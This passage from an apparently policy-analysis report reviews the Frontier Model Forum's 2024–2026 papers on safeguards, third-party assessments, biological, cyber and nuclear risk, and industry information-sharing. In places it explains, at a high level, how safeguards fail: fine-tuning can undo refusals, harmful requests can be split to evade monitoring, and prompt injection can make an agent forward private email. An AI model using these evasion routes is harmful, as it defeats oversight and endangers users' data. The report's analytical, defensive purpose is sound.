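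- support for outside defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The Forum acknowledged that these measures have weaknesses. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on a small dataset may restore it. A few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. The Forum therefore recommended using several layers of protection and testing both each layer alone and the whole system. It noted that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have. The report contains no firm-by-firm comparison like the one on baselines. The Forum attributed differences in firms' practices mainly to circumstances, such as whether a firm releases a model's weights or offers access only through its own servers.

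The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) completed the series on 4 August. The Forum described three functions for outside assessors: confirming a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, probing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledged that its members often want different things from such assessments and approach them differently, but it did not describe any firm's position.

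### The objection about independence

An industry body that writes papers with its members, and with their money, is likely to settle on what those members already do. Udbhav Tiwari made a broader version of this argument in Geneva, in a remark about self-regulation in social media. *Frontier AI auditing*, a report that proposes a system of outside audits, makes the related criticism that frontier AI receives less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance, and that companies' assessments of themselves are opaque. Both criticisms apply to the way the Forum produces its papers, though neither was made about them.

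The Frontier Model Forum says its member firms have technical and operational knowledge that outsiders lack, but that they are not its only source of expertise. For its taxonomy of biological evaluations, for example, it said it had consulted "a diverse group of external experts" in AI and biology.

*Third-Party Assessments* is a good test of both the objection and the replies, because the firms have a direct interest in how closely outsiders may examine them. Much of the text supports the objection. The Forum said that it was mainly describing approaches its members used or had considered, and that no standards yet existed. It called outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or beyond a capability threshold, but identified no case in which a developer must commission one. The developer decides when to involve assessors and how deeply. For open-ended assessments, the Forum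 even allowed a company to use its own employees, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for the original tests and safeguards.

Access is another weak point. The Forum advised developers to give assessors only the information necessary, to protect model weights and other sensitive property. *Frontier AI auditing* instead recommends deep access to non-public information and continuous monitoring. There are sound security reasons for limiting access, but an assessor who sees only what the developer considers necessary may miss a problem the developer has overlooked. The Forum also left rules for sharing an assessor's findings to future work, so a developer could follow the report and still keep an unfavourable result private.

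Although the report partly defends the Forum's members, a firm that took its advice seriously could receive an embarrassing assessment. The report tells reviewers to look for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, select favourable data or underestimate attackers. It advises them to repeat tests whose results fall close to a threshold, where a small error could change the decision. It also warns that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities accessible.

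This report gives the replies less support. It shows little sign of privileged technical access, since it contains no test results and does not describe an assessment of any particular model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* shows more, because its testing times and advice on low-refusal models plausibly come from experience inside the firms. As for outside experts, the Forum named METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, as examples of assessors, but did not say that either had contributed to the report or reviewed it.

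The objection therefore applies most strongly to what the Forum left out. For instance, it could have recommended that an outside assessor repeat the key tests before the release of any model that crosses a CBRN threshold. Six firms with different aims for third-party assessment may not have agreed to that, and a paper that depends on their consensus has no obvious way to include a requirement that one of them opposes.

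## What the biology, cyber and security workstreams produced

The biology workstream published four issue briefs between December 2024 and July 2025, while the cyber and security workstreams published none. In 2026 the Forum focused more on cyber and security and added a workstream on nuclear risks. It also set up a private information exchange for its members and took over a research fund.

### Biology

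By August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had an internal standing group of biosafety experts and had begun holding workshops with outside specialists from universities, companies and governments. The group met every two months and worked on threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The briefs appeared every two to three months.

Threat models were the only one of these subjects without its own brief, probably because a detailed account of an attack is the most dangerous thing the group could publish. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that domain experts will review all material before release. It worries about information hazards, which are facts that would help an attacker, and attention hazards, which arise when publicity alerts attackers to a possibility.

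In its brief of 20 December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum classified biological evaluations along two dimensions. One is the method: a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled study. The other is the domain, meaning the kind of ability under test:

- scientific knowledge, such as biological facts and concepts;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
- hazardous knowledge, which relates to a particular stage in creating a biological threat;
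- automation, meaning the ability to carry out such work independently and not just explain it.

A multiple-choice test of biological facts is therefore a benchmark of scientific knowledge. The appendix shows that developers and researchers had relied most on benchmarks. Of the 18 public documents it lists, 12 report benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies, with some overlap. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but only a controlled study directly measures how much a model helps a person.

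The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, dated 18 March 2025, sets out three levels of disclosure for developers deciding how much to publish about such tests.

| Tier | Who may see the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
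| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for improving a model's performance in tests |
| 3 | Those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The tier can depend on the test result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but might withhold the name if the test exposed a weakness that attackers could exploit. Once it had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months, it could tell more people. Many experts wanted developers to publish their techniques for improving performance in tests, but the Forum found too little consensus to put these in the public tier.

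This scheme makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's conclusions. If a model crosses a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The Forum also wanted the detailed methods of uplift studies to stay private or within trusted networks. There are good reasons for this, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Some of the experts argued for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

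The Frontier Model Forum then published the threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* on 12 May 2025. The core question is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". A novice using a model that crosses the threshold would still need materials and access to a laboratory, so they might not succeed.

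All six member firms had a version of this test in their frameworks, but they differed on whom it covered and what they compared the model with. Anthropic's version covered people with a basic scientific or technical background, while Meta's covered small groups of low or moderate skill. OpenAI compared the model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compared it with other publicly available research and tools. A new model that helped novices far more than anything available in 2021, but no more than existing free models, would therefore provide uplift by OpenAI's measure but not by Amazon's.

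The Forum also acknowledged that nobody had settled how much uplift is "significant". It advised developers to weigh several evaluations together but could not say which combination would be enough. The firms had agreed on what to ask about a model, but two firms could still reach different answers from the same evidence.

The last of the four briefs, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), came out on 30 July. It applies the five types of protection from *Frontier Mitigations* to biology and sorts safeguards by whether they operate in the model, in the system around it, or in society. The Forum marked which safeguards its members mention in their frameworks. Of 15 technical measures, only two appear in all six frameworks: training a model to refuse harmful requests, and automatically monitoring its inputs and outputs.

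Further training can undo a model's refusals, and users can evade monitoring by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts. The Forum noted that outright refusals may lead attackers to vary their methods and become harder to detect, so monitoring could sometimes replace refusals. It did not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers were still working out how to measure their resilience. It supported outside defences such as DNA screening, partly because other developers may eventually train equally capable models without safeguards.

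### Cyber and security in 2024

The security workstream had published first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, dated 31 July 2024, is about protecting models from theft, loss and misuse. Most of its advice is ordinary cybersecurity, as the Forum acknowledged. Under "least privilege", each person and program gets only the access they need. Under quorum-based access, at least two administrators must cooperate on a sensitive operation, so an attacker who steals one administrator's password cannot copy a model's weights with that password alone. The Forum also advised firms to encrypt the weights, watch for threats from their own staff, test their defences with simulated attacks and rehearse their response to incidents.

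The Forum presented these practices as a baseline. It did not match them to particular attackers or levels of model capability, so a firm could not use the brief to decide, for example, how much protection a model with dangerous biological abilities needs against a foreign intelligence service. The Forum promised more detailed papers on practices unique to frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's next security brief, *AI for Cyber Defense*, dated 22 November 2024, explains how defenders could use AI to sort alerts, analyse incidents, find and fix software flaws, monitor public sources for threats and train staff. The Forum wanted people to keep making the important decisions, and considered AI unsuitable for tasks that require perfect accuracy. Much of the brief lists possible uses, but it also cites some results. In a randomised trial by researchers at Microsoft, a member firm, security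 staff with access to AI resolved incidents faster, and an AI agent at Google, also a member, found an unknown flaw in SQLite.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page lists both briefs, and the annual report credits no others to AI-Cyber. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* includes shared approaches to evaluations and thresholds among the workstream's aims, but by the end of 2025 the Forum had published no paper devoted to either for cyber risks. For biology, it had published one brief on evaluations, one on thresholds, and two on other topics.

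Lack of access to experts is an unlikely explanation, because the Forum had begun to convene specialists in cyber threats and evaluations by August 2024. It may have lacked staff to turn their discussions into papers, since nobody is known to have filled the security posts it advertised. Agreement may also have been harder to reach, because restricting the ability to find software flaws would hinder defenders as much as attackers.

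### The turn to cyber in 2026

AI-Cyber's first full treatment of its subject was *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum published on 13 February 2026. It was the first in the Forum's series of technical reports to deal with a single area of risk, and it covers thresholds, evaluations and safeguards together. The biology briefs evidently served as a template, since some passages are nearly identical.

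The Frontier Model Forum identified two core cyber thresholds in its members' frameworks. One is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated cyberattacks, which corresponds to the threshold for biology. The other is whether an AI system can carry out an entire attack on its own. Nearly every firm also treated the discovery of zero-days as a sign of serious danger. In their frameworks, the firms generally paid less attention to how AI might help highly skilled and well-funded attackers, although the Forum acknowledged that these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

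Developers were still measuring cyber capabilities in different ways, and no benchmark allowed a comparison of all six firms. The report lists nine benchmarks that member firms cite. Three firms cite Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and three cite SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that Meserole used in his testimony. Only one firm cites each of the other seven.

The Forum warned that a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. This happened to Cybench when Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete all of its tasks, according to Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the web version of his testimony. Anthropic reported the result in April, less than two months after the Forum's report.

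On 3 June the Forum published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which covers AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. The main danger it describes is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, hidden text in a stranger's email might cause an agent to forward private messages to the attacker. This attack works only if the agent can read untrusted material, reach private data and communicate with the outside world. One proposed defence is never to give an agent all three abilities at once, though this makes it less useful.

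The Forum divided responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, the outside services that agents contact, and users. It also distinguished several layers of control:

- the model, which developers can train to give trusted instructions priority;
- the surrounding system, which can confine the agent to a restricted environment and screen for attacks;
- the harness, the software that manages the agent's memory and its sequence of actions;
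- the external tools, which developers can vet before connecting them.

Training and attack detectors reduce the chance of a successful attack but cannot rule it out. The Forum therefore recommended fixed limits that the agent cannot override, such as blocking its access to certain files. It also recommended human approval for risky or irreversible actions, but warned that users may approve requests without reading them. This brief is much more specific to AI than the July 2024 brief, but both rely on the principle of least privilege.

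Later in 2026 the Forum released a framework for rating the severity of failures in a model's cyber safeguards, which it describes in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

The Frontier Model Forum gave biology less attention in public. Its list of papers to July 2026 has no brief solely on biology for a full year after July 2025. The next, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, is dated 31 July 2026. In it, the Forum warned that agents could let people without the necessary training use specialised biological software, and could also increase the harm experts can cause. The consensus threshold of 2025 had covered only non-experts. The Forum wanted developers to test agents and tools together, since either might seem safer alone.

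### The nuclear workstream

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* deals with nuclear and radiological threats, including attacks on facilities that process such materials. The Forum spent much of 2025 on preliminary research into nuclear risks. The workstream's first publication, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (30 January 2026), is a research update on the security of civilian materials and facilities. The Forum considered this field better protected than biology or cybersecurity because it has physical barriers and mature security rules. However, the secrecy of nuclear information makes it harder to decide which safeguards an AI model needs.

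Much of the outside expertise came through the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). A VCDNP report draws on two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, and on consultations it arranged with the Forum. It concludes that reducing the risks will fall disproportionately to nuclear security specialists, and recommends permanent channels between them and AI developers. The Forum also funded the workshops behind the VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), an independent paper. Its biography of Zaheed Kara mentions that he has led work on AI and nuclear security, which supports GovAI's account of his role.

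### Information-sharing

The member firms also share material that they consider too sensitive to publish. They signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, the month in which the Forum published its reporting tiers and suggested itself as a trusted network for sharing evaluation datasets. All six firms are parties to the agreement, and participation is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page gives three categories:

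- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) or a method of corrupting its training data;
- threats, such as information about people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to assist with CBRN threats, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum provides the rules and the legal and technical infrastructure for the exchange, which Laura Courchesne oversees. According to the Forum's update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The update does not explain whether firms send material to each other directly or through the Forum's staff, or whether every member receives everything.

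The Forum reported that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had exchanged the kinds of information covered by the agreement, but its examples included no specific threat or capability of concern. It gave no figures and described no case in which a warning from one firm led another to fix a model. The exchange clearly exists, but we can't judge its effect on safety from this evidence.

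The Forum also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have both legitimate and harmful uses. This work may explain some of the gap in its published output. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers, and to build further channels with governments where needed.

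### The AI Safety Fund

The $12 million AI Safety Fund paid outside researchers to study some of the same risks. Its money came from the Forum's four founders and four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute at first administered the fund independently. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over management of the fund.

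| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Meridian Institute | Frontier Model Forum |
| Date | Opened April 2024 | Awarded November 2025 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Subjects | Biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

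The two rounds total about $9.2 million, while the Frontier Model Forum puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million. Grants outside the two rounds may explain the difference. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. The handover made the fund less independent, because AI developers pay for the organisation that now manages research into the risks of their models.

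Researchers completed the fund's two main biology benchmarks before the handover. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote 322 questions that combine text with original photographs and microscope images. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the test measures how well a model can give practical help when laboratory work goes wrong. SecureBio makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

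SecureBio and its co-authors reported in April 2025 that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. Developers have since released much stronger models, so o3's score no longer shows what AI can do. The test measures only advice, and a novice with good advice may still fail in the lab.

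The other benchmark, by Nemesys Insights, contains about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It follows the stages of a possible attack so developers can see where a model would be most harmful and strengthen its safeguards there. In December 2025, the dataset and the research papers about it were still awaiting review for information hazards.

In June 2025, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, announced funding for a large controlled study of whether AI advice helps people in a real laboratory. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. The biosafety threshold requires this kind of direct evidence. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them.
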